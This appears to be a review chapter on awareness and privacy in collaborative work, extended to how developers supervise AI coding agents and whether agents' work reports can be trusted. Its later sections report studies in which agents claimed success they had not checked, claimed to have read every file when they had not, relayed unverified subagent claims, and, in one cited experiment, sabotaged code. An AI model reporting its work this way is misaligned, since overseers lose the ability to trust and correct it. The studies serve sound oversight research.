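Displays can also change the work they show. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a phone factory in southern China with 14,000 employees. Its managers wanted everyone's work to be visible so they could spot problems and copy good methods between production lines. The floor was open from end to end, screens and whiteboards showed each line's output, and hat colours showed people's jobs.

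Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three managers knew who they were. Their new colleagues soon taught them the official method, for use whenever a manager or customer came near, and a faster one for the rest of the time.

For example, workers had to put protective covers with bar-code labels on circuit boards. The official method was to take a board out, put on its label and cover, and return later to scan it. Workers instead scanned the labels while they were still on the roll and put them on the covers in advance. One of the students estimated that this made applying the labels at least four times faster. When managers came by, the workers went back to the slower method, so Bernstein saw output fall when someone was supervising a line. Researchers usually expect the opposite, the "Hawthorne effect", in which people work better because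 someone is studying them.

The workers were hiding faster methods, not laziness. They earned a flat rate for each shift, so they had no financial reason to find these methods. They said that managers would want data to prove that a new method was better, and that explaining it took more effort than hiding it. Some lines put extra people on jobs that fell behind, and when visitors came, a supervisor led those people to a rest area.

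The open floor made all this easier, because workers could see a manager's hat from far away. It also made the displays unreliable. On one line, the board comparing hourly output with the target showed a perfect match, but the student working there suspected that the man reporting the numbers was adjusting them.

In the experiment that followed, Bernstein hung curtains around some of the lines. Managers could no longer watch these lines from across the floor, but workers on each line could still see one another. The hidden lines' output rose significantly and stayed higher during the five-month study. Bernstein argues that privacy let workers use and improve their own methods without distraction. The result comes from one factory, where workers were already concealing better methods, so hiding a group without such methods might not raise output. With the lines hidden, managers still couldn't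 learn the faster methods and teach them to other lines.

Observation can also make people work harder. Bernstein's later review, *Making Transparency Transparent*, lists several studies in which monitoring motivated performance. But electronic monitoring, such as software that counts calls or keystrokes, seems to have almost no effect on performance on average. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found that electronic monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and was weakly associated with more stress (0.11) and less job satisfaction (−0.10). Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples and also found more stress and no evidence that monitoring improves performance. An average near zero can include gains in some jobs and losses in others. Employers also choose whom to monitor, which can distort comparisons between workplaces.

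The factory result may not carry over directly to people who work at home. The factory workers behaved differently when a manager was near because they could see him coming. Someone whose laptop reports her activity can't tell when her manager is looking, so she may try to look busy all day. Messaging programs already encourage this by marking people as "away" when their keyboards are idle, even if they are thinking about a problem or reading on paper. Someone can appear busy just by nudging the mouse now and then.

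Employers can also watch remote staff without installing anything new, because staff create records just by doing their jobs. Records like those in the Microsoft study could show a manager when a particular employee stopped answering messages.

### Is the conflict inherent?

Hudson and Smith call the two trade-offs fundamental "and in some sense unavoidable". Most later researchers have agreed, but Roecker and Magerkurth (2007) disagree. The experiments suggest that both sides are partly right.

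Awareness displays often send more information than the watcher needs. In Dabbish and Kraut's study, guessers who saw icons got much less information than those who saw the live screen, but they timed their questions just as well. Designers can remove the excess without making anyone less aware of what matters for the task.

Sharing more information can even increase your privacy. Neustaedter and colleagues point out that a colleague who sees that you are reading intently is less likely to interrupt you. They use a theory that divides privacy into solitude (freedom from interruption), confidentiality (control over who knows what about you) and autonomy (control over how you present yourself). When a display shows that you are reading, you give up a little confidentiality for more solitude. This depends on your colleague being considerate, as the IBM example shows.

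The conflict between awareness and privacy is hardest to avoid when the information colleagues would find useful is also private. For example, a picture clear enough to show that someone is unavailable because she is kissing her partner is also clear enough to embarrass her. A display that shows only "unavailable" protects her, but a colleague with an urgent question then can't judge whether to interrupt anyway.

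Designers therefore have to decide what to give up. The table compares four choices.

| The design gives up | Example | What people gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | The shadow view, or an icon for each jumper | The person shown keeps some privacy, and the watcher is less distracted | The watcher may not see why someone is busy or needs help |
| Reciprocity | The link between Palo Alto and Portland, where people could look without being noticed | Watchers can check on colleagues without disturbing them | The person shown can't tell who is looking or hold them responsible |
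| Permanence | A live picture that nobody stores | Nobody can examine past behaviour | Colleagues who were away learn nothing |
| Control by the person shown | A status that software sets from keyboard activity | The display stays current without effort | People can't choose what to reveal, and may start to fake it |

Hudson and Smith list three difficulties with reciprocity, the rule that people can see whoever sees them, which seems like the fairest rule because ordinary rooms usually work that way. First, it makes every connected space public, which is unsuitable at home. Second, it means little when everyone is connected all the time. Third, if looking at someone changes that person's screen, glancing around a virtual office disturbs everyone in it. Hudson and Smith compare this to running down a hall while talking loudly.

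Boyle and colleagues built Nanana, a video link designed to keep both reciprocity and control. Partners always saw each other equally clearly. The picture sharpened only when both sat close to their cameras, and either could block it by putting a hand over the lens. The link joined only two people, and the same rule would be much harder to apply to a group of thirty.

Keeping no lasting record would have kept Paul's evening private, but Ines would have found nothing in the morning. A team could instead store each change to a document, with its author, and discard the times at which people opened it or stopped typing. Ines would still learn that two routes have gone, which she needs to know, and the team would not keep a record of Paul's hours, which he might reasonably object to.

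When people decide what to show, they forget to update their status or set it to suit themselves. Sensors keep status more current. Dabbish and Kraut cite a study in which a laptop's sensors could be used to tell, with over 82% accuracy, whether managers and programmers were interruptible. But people care about control when the stakes are high. Most of those who told Neustaedter and colleagues that they would use blurred video at home set conditions, such as choosing the room and camera angle and being able to switch the camera off. When they switch it off, a colleague can't tell what the blank screen means, just as Cramton's students couldn't tell what silence meant. The person may be getting dressed, may have gone out, or may just want an hour to work alone.

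## How do people keep track of AI agents that work while they are away?

An AI agent has no privacy to protect, so the person who runs it can record nearly everything it does. If Ines had left the bus table to an agent instead of to Paul when she went home, the next morning she could have opened a log of every web page it had read and every row it had deleted. She could also have asked it why two routes were missing and had an answer in seconds, instead of waiting until noon for Paul to log in.

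She would still have had to look at the log, though, and it might have been very long. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single task. At an average adult's reading speed of 238 words a minute, that would take about 13 minutes to read. The paper also cites a study in which agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word), six to nine times as fast as people read.

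People who record everything their agents do may check only part of it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), researchers recorded every program, message and game event while agents running on a Google model played together, and could watch the run on a live dashboard. They assigned an extra agent to watch for cheating and read a sample of the logs themselves. Neither check turned up any cheating.

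An agent can also lose its own history. A language model works from a limited amount of text, called its context. When the context fills up, the software condenses the earlier part. A new session normally starts without the previous conversation, unless somebody has saved notes for the agent to read. *MemoSync* (2026) asked 12 developers what they wanted an agent to keep and when they had been unable to monitor or control its memory, then proposed that developers and agents manage this memory together. So Ines can question an agent at any hour, but it answers from whatever text is still in its context.

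### What is left to watch, notice and hear

An agent has no hands or face, so it gives off very little consequential communication. Developers rely on signs such as Copilot's blinking dot and try to notice when it stops. The dot shows that the program is running, but not what it is doing. People can tell more when the work itself is visible. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, built an agent that works in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. It adds elements step by step, and a small figure on the canvas marks where it is working. One designer said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Seeing the steps only helps someone who is looking at the canvas at the time.

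Feedthrough, the information people get from changes to the work itself, survives best as a source of awareness when an agent works overnight. In the morning, people can compare the files with the old versions and see every difference. The comparison won't show why the agent made a change. Change awareness has the same weakness when the other author is a person, but an agent may change far more in one night than a person would.

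Agents produce plenty of intentional communication, including reports on their work, questions, and often comments on each step. The comments resemble the remarks that City dealers made to nobody in particular, but the dealers' colleagues could overhear those while doing something else. A developer has to read an agent's comments and questions, so an agent may be waiting for an answer in a window that nobody has open.

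### Supervising several agents at once

Agents can take minutes or longer to finish a task, and many developers start another agent while they wait. In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their own organisation at Microsoft who regularly did this. Half were doctoral students on internships. Most ran two to four agents at a time, most commonly three.

All 14 participants found it hard to keep track. Ten arranged their windows so they could see every agent at a glance, but turning away even briefly often meant missing something. What they missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. One participant would switch to another session and find that "it's stuck there". Another described discovering these late as "wasting my agent's time". A third returned to a window and could not remember what the agent there was supposed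 to do.

Long and colleagues grouped the ways people coped into five practices, and built a tool, ParallelPilot, to support each of them.

| Practice | What developers already did | What the tool added |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Broke the work into small tasks and prepared files and instructions for each | A graph of which tasks depend on which, and a suggested order |
| Isolating | Divided the code or the tasks so that agents would not overwrite each other's work | A warning when two tasks would change the same file |
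| Logging | Kept text files of decisions and results | Automatic records at three levels of detail |
| Observing | Arranged all the agents' windows within view | A dashboard with a card for each task |
| Triaging | Clicked between windows and watched for blinking dots to stop | A card that blinks yellow when an agent needs an answer |

A language model writes the summaries on the dashboard and helps pick out the agents that need attention, so a developer who relies on the dashboard is trusting a second model's interpretation of the agents' logs.

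In August 2026, 16 developers from the same company tried ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes to work on one small app with it and 20 minutes on another without it. Each app came with six tickets, which are short written requests for a change. Without ParallelPilot, the developers could still open as many Copilot sessions as they liked, ask for a plan and keep notes. The ratings in the lower part of the table run from 1 to 7.

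| Measure | Without the tool | With it | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "Noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
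| Found tracking the agents an effort | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

People completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot, though some of their changes may have been incorrect. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched a change in the code, but nobody had to review the code or merge it into the project. Some of the gain may also have come from the advice in a short video about the five practices, which participants watched before using the tool. But six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they learned from it when they worked without it, which would have narrowed the gap.

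The tool may have made people feel slightly more in control, because a test with 16 people can easily miss a small improvement. But the test was big enough to detect large changes in how well they noticed what was happening. If feeling informed and feeling in control went together, both ratings should have risen by similar amounts.

### Why progress is easier to see than quality

Software can detect when an agent has finished, failed, asked a question or gone quiet, and ParallelPilot raises an alert for each of these. These alerts don't show whether the agent is doing the right work. For example, if Ines's agent deleted the two closed routes, its card would still turn green. Whether it should have deleted them depends on what she wanted the report to cover, and she may never have written that down. A dashboard can't judge this for her, so she would have to compare the table with her own purpose.

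When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to check, nine of the 16 participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. Long and colleagues suggest that the tool focused people on keeping work moving. One participant noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward", with fewer follow-up questions and less close inspection.

The bookkeeping that the tool removed may have been useful. Without the tool, people who switched between agents had to work out again what each one had been doing, and some said this refreshed their memory. One described having the tool do this as "giving up my internal representation". These remarks come from interviews held straight after the experiment, and the experiment did not test how well anyone understood the code. If the participants are right, a tool that does the tracking can help people see when to step in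 but leave them less prepared to do so.

People also don't always act well on alerts. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which agents sabotaged the code, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. Deliberate sabotage is a harsh test, but ordinary mistakes can look just as plausible and usually come without a warning.

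### Looking for an answer in a long record

Nobody reads a whole log for long, so supervisors have to decide which parts to open. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most looked at an agent's steps only after it had finished, while others also watched along the way when a task was ambiguous or risky. They doubted the agents' own summaries, which described actions without giving evidence for them, and preferred to see the actions themselves. (How far such summaries deserve trust is the subject of the next section.)

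Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which turns an agent's log into a diagram called an execution trace. Each point is an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Larger points took longer, and failed actions are red. Clicking a point brings up the matching part of the log. The user can also go back to an earlier point, give a new instruction, and let the agent continue from there, which keeps the work up to that point.

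One user asked an agent to compare two ways of building an interface and present the result as a web page, but the page never appeared. The trace diagram marked three errors in red, and he opened them one by one. The first came from a search service that temporarily refused further requests, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent lacked permission to write files and couldn't save its notes. For this explanation he again relied on a summary, found at the last point on the diagram, but he could check it against the errors he had just read.

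Yan and colleagues compared the diagrams with ordinary logs by giving 20 people excerpts from ten real runs, each with a multiple-choice question about what had happened or what had gone wrong. Everyone saw five as diagrams and five as plain text.

| | Plain log | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |

This is a large gain, but the researchers tested their own tool on questions they had written, and people knew from those questions what to look for. Someone coming back to a finished run has to think of the question first, and Ines had no question about the table on the morning she skipped it.

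In longer sessions with eight expert users, people typically started from the conversation with the agent, found the part of the run that mattered to them, and opened only those details. Six of the eight spent most of their time in the diagram panel, as measured by cursor position. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers, explains that people may read without touching the mouse or leave a panel open while they look elsewhere, so a record of a supervisor's own viewing is about as ambiguous as the label "viewed by Ines, 9:04".

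### When people stay and when they leave

In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 171 users of coding agents and described two styles of working to them. In one, the developer hands over a task, is free while the agent works, and then has to judge the result. In the other, the developer and agent work through the task together, which requires continuous attention but leads to few misunderstandings and gives the developer a good grasp of the result.

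For a familiar task that was easy to check, 34% of respondents leaned towards working together with the agent, compared with 78% for a subtle task in an unfamiliar part of the system. The question described the advantages of each style, so the answers show that developers who accept that trade-off prefer to stay with the agent when mistakes would be hard to spot, but not that staying prevents misunderstandings. One respondent wanted the agent to work alone and raise only "a small number of material decisions at checkpoints".

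*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found similar wishes in another survey of developers. Of those who answered, 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. A pause protects the developer only if she notices it, and the people who talked to Long and colleagues often missed their agents' pauses. In the 2026 survey, 57% watched their agents' output and stepped in when needed, which means they were not really away while the agents worked.

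Ververs and colleagues also asked about "togetherness", meaning how well each of two programming partners knows what the other understands, which is close to common ground. Among developers who had experienced at least a moderate degree of togetherness with both people and agents, about as many had experienced their highest degree with an agent as with another person. However, a developer can report only her own side of it, and two people with different assumptions can be sure that they understand each other, as Clark and his son were about the shell.

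Both surveys rely on what people say they do. Ververs and colleagues recruited respondents through personal contacts and LinkedIn. Most worked in Germany, but their answers were similar to those from elsewhere.

Records of real sessions are more direct evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises two large collections. In 11,579 sessions with Cursor and Copilot, developers rarely specified a task fully at the start, and they refined their requests and actively managed the agent throughout. In 6,000 sessions where people typed commands to agents, only 44% of the code the agents wrote survived into the final commits. This suggests that developers did a lot of checking and correcting, but they had to be present to type a correction. A record of the conversation doesn't show whether a developer was reading every line or away from the computer during a long gap between messages.

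### Finding the work again and remembering what it was for

Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, describe a person who asks an agent to make a worksheet program keep its line breaks both on screen and in exported PDFs, and then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it is done. In fact it has fixed only the version on screen. To continue, the person needs three things, which Hapuarachchi and Edwards think people tend to confuse:

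- The agent has to have kept running after its window closed (execution continuity).
- The person has to find the right piece of work again (workspace recognition).
- The person has to recall the goal, see what changed, and choose a sensible next instruction (context recovery).

Ordinary software already provides the first, and a well-named list of sessions helps with the second. The third is harder. Hapuarachchi and Edwards cite a study of 10,000 programming sessions in which programmers returning to their work rarely started editing again within a minute, and usually looked around for the context first. Their work had not changed while they were away, but an agent's work has. If the software has condensed the early part of the conversation, the original request may no longer be in the agent's context either, which leaves the written record as the only place to find it. Seven of the 14 people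 that Long and colleagues interviewed kept notes on their agents' work, and some reread them to catch up. One said of this habit, "I'm not looking at code."

Omo gives each piece of work a fixed place. In one version, people build rooms in the game Minecraft, and screens on the walls show their agents live. In the other, each project has a room with desks in a programming tool, and the latest code changes are one step away from the desk. Returning to a place is meant to remind people what they intended to do there.

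Nobody has tested whether the rooms help people. Hapuarachchi and Edwards have used them since October 2026 and say they have no evidence that the rooms benefit anyone else. They also cite research in which walking through a doorway made people forget things, and an experiment in which going back to the first room did not restore the memory. They plan to compare the rooms with a list of well-named sessions and with a fixed two-dimensional layout. They will count a return to the work as successful if the person can say what the work was for and what has changed, and then give the agent a sensible next instruction. This test is stricter than those used for ParallelPilot and VibeTrace because a person can't pass it just by being quick.

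### When the agent misses what the person did

An agent can also miss changes that a person makes. Suppose Ines learns that one of the closed routes will reopen in September and puts its row back by hand. If her agent is still working from a plan to delete both routes, it may remove the row again.

Son and colleagues saw this kind of conflict when they tested their first Figma agent with 10 professional designers. After each step, the agent compared the canvas with its earlier state, but it couldn't tell who had made each change, which Gutwin and Greenberg call authorship. It sometimes undid a designer's edit or misread what the edit was for, and the designers who had experienced this stopped intervening.

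The second version, CLEO, keeps separate accounts of what the designer and the agent did, both during a run and between runs. It changes its plan only when the designer's edits conflict with it or point in a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks, then reviewed recordings of the session the next day and explained their choices. Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns, each running from a request to the end of the agent's work on it.

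| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.20% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked on the canvas alongside it | 33.73% |
| Changed the instructions or gave a new task | 26.67% |
| Stopped it early | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a designer could do several of these in one turn. In 29.8% of turns, the designer did nothing except leave the agent to work. Those who worked alongside the agent copied its unfinished pieces for their own use, completed a part it hadn't reached, or made a change themselves to show it what they wanted. Several said it was easier to make fine adjustments directly than to explain them in words, much like Kraut and colleagues' helper who wanted to point at the derailleur. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often watched from start to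 finish, and held back even when they saw a problem, to find out how well it would perform.

The percentages measure what people did, not how often CLEO interpreted an edit correctly. The second study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the extra involvement came from the new tracking. The designers were also at their screens during the sessions, whereas someone who edits a file on Monday and restarts the agent on Thursday can't see it misinterpret the edit.

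Recording who made an edit is also easier than working out what the edit means. A designer who changes the colour of one button may want the agent to change all the others, or may just be trying something out. The designers in the first study expected the agent "to understand why they intervened". Tam and Greenberg doubted that a program could tell a returning colleague why a change was made, and telling an agent is no easier.

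### Do Cramton's five failures recur?

Cramton described five ways that people in dispersed teams misread each other. A person and an agent also work apart and depend on written messages, so they may have the same problems. The studies document some of these problems directly between people and agents, but other parts of the comparison are so far only analogy.

| Cramton's failure | Documented with agents | Analogy only |
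|---|---|---|
| Context not communicated | An agent chose an app's visual style without asking, and the user wanted another | Agents misjudge a person's deadlines or workload |
| Unevenly distributed information | An agent undid designers' edits because it had no record of who had made them | One agent works from a decision that the developer changed in a session with another |
| Differences in salience | Questions that needed an answer went unnoticed among long logs and many windows | An agent gives too little weight to the point its user cared about most |
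| Differences in speed | Agents produce text several times as fast as people read it | People reply to a state of the work that has already changed |
| Uncertain meaning of silence | A stalled agent looked like a working one | An agent takes a person's silence as consent |

In the first case, from VibeTrace, a user asked an agent for a simple web app that suggests meals, and the agent chose a look he didn't like. He went back to the point just before it started building and told it to agree on the design with him first. VibeTrace then turned his correction into a standing instruction, and the agent asked about the design at the start of his next similar project. This is a promising way to keep context between sessions, but there is little evidence yet that it improves the work. On 20 test tasks, an agent with such instructions solved 68% and one without them solved 65%, a difference no larger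 than the usual variation between runs. The feedback in this experiment came from automated tests instead of people.

The best evidence is about quiet sessions, which may mean that the agent is working, waiting for an answer, stuck or finished. Before the ParallelPilot experiment, 11 of the 16 participants said they had missed changes in an agent's status. Status labels can also be wrong. Hapuarachchi and Edwards found that their own label still read "working" after the agent had reported that it was done. They concluded that a label should show people where to look and that people should judge from the output. Their software never submits an instruction by itself, because the window might be showing a login or an approval request instead of the agent.

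Unlike Cramton's students, a developer can find out why an agent is silent by opening its window, without worrying about seeming impatient. That removes most of the waiting during which the students' guesses about their partners grew harsher. But people can still misjudge why an agent failed. A user who saw only that the web page was missing might have concluded that the model wasn't capable of the task, when nobody had given it permission to save files.

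## Can an agent's own report replace watching it work?

When Ines comes back in the morning, she will probably read her agent's work report first. Suppose the whole report is "Checked all twelve routes and removed the two that have closed. Done." She can confirm the removal by looking at the table, which now has ten rows. But the table doesn't show whether the agent checked all twelve routes, just as a note from Paul about the two closures would not have told her whether he had checked the other ten.

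The shortened table is feedthrough, so it shows the result of the edit even if the report omits the edit. A report is intentional communication, and the model that writes it also chooses what to include. People depend on reports most for work that changes nothing, such as reading, testing and checking, because the only other trace of that work is in the log.

When nobody watches an agent work, more decisions depend on its report. Developers use the report to choose what to inspect and what to accept. An agent that takes over in a new session may have only the previous agent's notes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that once the first reader accepts a claim, nobody may recheck it, because whoever continues the work reads the report instead of retracing the actions behind it.

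### How often reports go beyond the record

Yang and colleagues studied coding-agent sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers chose to share. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 reports that clearly described work on a task. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and commands that came before it, and another checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, whatever the reason for the error. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

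They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. Individual claims were unfaithful less often. The scores Yang and colleagues give for their automatic detector, described below, imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they tested it on were unfaithful.

To find out what kinds of errors occur, they examined a different set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims. Some fell into more than one category, so the counts in the table total more than 339.

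| Category | Claims | Example of a claim | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | A rebuilt plugin "should start normally" | The plugin had passed a test with a stand-in for the real program, and it hung when the user tried it |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The number of pending to-dos had gone from 6 to 14 | The agent had added four, which made ten |
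| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A tool doesn't print its closing message in a trial run | The user had a trial run that printed it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix was "already on that PR" | The pull request had merged over an hour before the agent made the fix |

The 69.3% covers errors that users noticed, so it doesn't apply to the random sample. Users tend to notice overstated success because the software then fails when they use it. They may never notice a wrong explanation of a fault that has since gone away.

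These cases came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which identified 16,118 episodes across 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had inaccurately reported its own work. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common.

The share of episodes involving self-reporting problems rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so the rise doesn't show that false reports became more frequent. It may partly reflect a move to command-line agents, where the share was higher than in code editors (26.66% against 20.36%). The rise was not statistically significant within either group. The figures include only episodes in which a developer objected, so they exclude false reports that everybody believed.

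### "Done", in the wrong repository

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent was working on a contributor's pull request, which came from a fork and conflicted with the main project. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then pushed (uploaded) the new commit to GitHub and reported "Done."

A pull request follows one branch, a named line of changes, in one repository. This one followed a branch in the contributor's fork, but the agent had created a new branch in the main repository and pushed to that, so the pull request had not changed. The developer found out by looking at the pull request, which still showed conflicts, and questioned the agent's report. The agent first pushed to the branch name it expected, which had no effect. It eventually discovered that it had been using the wrong repository, pushed the commit to the fork, and checked that the pull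 request now pointed to that commit and was ready to merge.

The agent had done real work before it wrote "Done", and a reader could have found evidence of 225 passed tests and a successful push. But neither showed whether the commit had reached the pull request. The developer took "done" to mean that the pull request was ready, which the agent had not checked and had no record to show.

Sorting out such a claim usually takes more than one exchange. Across 286 cases, Yang and colleagues found an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases pull the averages up. The minutes leave out the time between an agent's output and the user's next message, so they don't measure the user's effort. The figures also exclude claims that nobody challenged, which may have caused more trouble.

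Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages drawn at random from other sessions. Yang and colleagues did not match the two sets for how badly the task was going, so some of the dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at software that still didn't work.

### Claims to have read everything

The developer could catch the false "Done" because a pull request is there to look at. If the task is to read a hundred files and give an opinion, there is nothing similar to check. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench for this situation. It has five tasks, each asking for a one-page brief based on 100 to 519 files:

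- a security audit of a billing service
- a review of an organisation's computing infrastructure
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work

Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers used the logs to measure which files each agent had read. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the output of the agent's commands. Seeing a file's name in a list was not enough.

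A run that touched every file counted as complete. For each of the other runs, a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. It judged whether the report disclosed the gap, omitted it, or stated that the agent had read everything. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each set of files and recorded how many each report missed.

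| What happened in the run | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report on such a run misleading if it claimed a full review or didn't mention that files went unread, and 80.4% of these reports were misleading. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

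Some of the claims were false. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other claims were true but could mislead. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling a file checks that the computer can translate it into a runnable form, and doesn't show the agent the file's contents.

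Smyth and colleagues stress that runs with a false claim of full coverage missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of complete runs. But runs that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim did not cause the misses. Admissions were especially common for the proofs, where the planted errors were hard to spot. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. It reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had appeared in its context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Someone who reads an honest admission at least knows that there may be more to find.

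Reading everything didn't guarantee a correct report either. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a flawed step, some reports approved the proof and restated the step correctly, as if the model had recognised a familiar argument without checking what was written. Those reports also claimed that every step had a justification, though the flawed step had none.

### Does it help to share out the reading?

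An agent can hand parts of a long task to other agents, called subagents, which work separately and send back their results. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running six of the models another 1,200 times, with instructions to use subagents in half the runs and not to use them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
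| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that left a file unread, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among those incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all 600 reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty, which is right for the reviews that stayed incomplete. The last row, which follows from the two above it, matters more to a person deciding how to run an agent. There the result is better with subagents, because fewer gaps were left to hide and so fewer reports hid one.

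The coordinator agent relies mainly on its subagents' reports to know what they read, so it is in much the same position as the person who reads the coordinator's report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them."

### How much weight the figures can bear

The tasks in OverclaimBench ask for a brief, and a competent reviewer might search a large set of files for likely problems instead of reading them all, so leaving files unread is not always a fault. The 409 explicit false claims are the firmest result. The 213 silences are more open to dispute, although the instructions asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

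Smyth and colleagues counted a run as complete if the agent touched every file, which probably makes the agents look better than they were. In 17.8% of these runs, the agent had seen less than half of the lines. In another, GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the lines.

The choice of tasks has the opposite effect. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made the collections large and scattered because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. We can infer little from the 67.9% about a request to fix one function.

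Using a model as the judge is less of a weakness here than it might be, because the researchers had already measured the agent's reading and the model only had to classify the wording of the report. They had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or only left out the gap, and both count as misleading. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that it was accurate, since it could have misread a certain phrase the same way each time.

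Yang and colleagues' sample is closer to ordinary work, but their annotations depend more on judgement. The second author checked the first's annotations but did not annotate independently. The 37.24% may be too low, because claims they could not settle or did not pick out added nothing to it. The developers were early adopters with public projects. People in a company with stricter review might catch more errors, or fewer if they rely on the reports more.

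Some of the models Smyth and colleagues tested also have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, is dated 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 follows the Fable 5 they used. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the flags cover many kinds of behaviour, and an agent's report could be wrong without being flagged. Smyth and colleagues tested neither new model, so there is no comparable rate for them.

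Improvements that companies announce may also not show up in this kind of test. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Opus 5, released later, still misled in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate in OverclaimBench. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

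### Attaching the evidence to the claim

Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should identify the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and anything left unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent filtered the output of a tool that looks for errors in code, leaving only a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but there was at least one error. If the report had included that line, a reader could have seen that it showed the tool had finished but not whether it had found errors. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether people make better decisions with such reports.

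A program can also build the links afterwards. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside an agent and copies its messages, commands and results. A model then groups these records into steps and connects the steps with labelled links, showing for example that a test checked a file or that a table supports a conclusion. A reviewer can follow the links from a claim in the final report back to the output behind it.

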